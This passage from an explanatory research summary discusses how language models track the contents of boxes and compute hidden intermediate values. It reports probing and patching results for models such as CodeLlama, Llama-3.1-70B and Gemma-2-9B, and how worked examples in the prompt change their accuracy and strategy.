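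In other tasks, language models can compute an intermediate value without writing it out. When Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country where a given city lies, it first worked out the country, and replacing the directions that represented the country changed the answer. At the last word of the prompt, a probe could still decode the country 92% to 100% of the time, but replacing the entire vector there had no effect. No comparable test exists yet for a whole set of boxes, such as replacing every vector between the last change and the question, then asking about each box.

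### Better prompts and other questions

In their main experiments, Tang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, and the models did poorly. After one change to a box, CodeLlama listed the box's exact contents in 13% of cases, excluding boxes that had become empty. Llama-3.1-70B scored 29% with empty boxes included. Most of the causal experiments therefore used texts for which the model named at least the first object correctly. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy after one change rose to 91%.

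Examples in the prompt may also change how a model reaches its answer. In CodeLlama without examples, removing something from a box affected the answer more if that box was listed near the one in the question. With two examples, this pattern mostly disappeared in CodeLlama but remained in Gemma-2-9B. A model that answers correctly nine times out of ten might use the box-specific information that CodeLlama ignored, but the main probing experiments don't test this.

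The form of the question could also matter. Tang and colleagues asked what a box contains, as did Oh and Demberg, so the model had to start from a box and find the objects in it. A model that has to say where an object is, as in Drożdż and Heilbron's stories, may not need to gather entries for a box or suppress anything that has left it.
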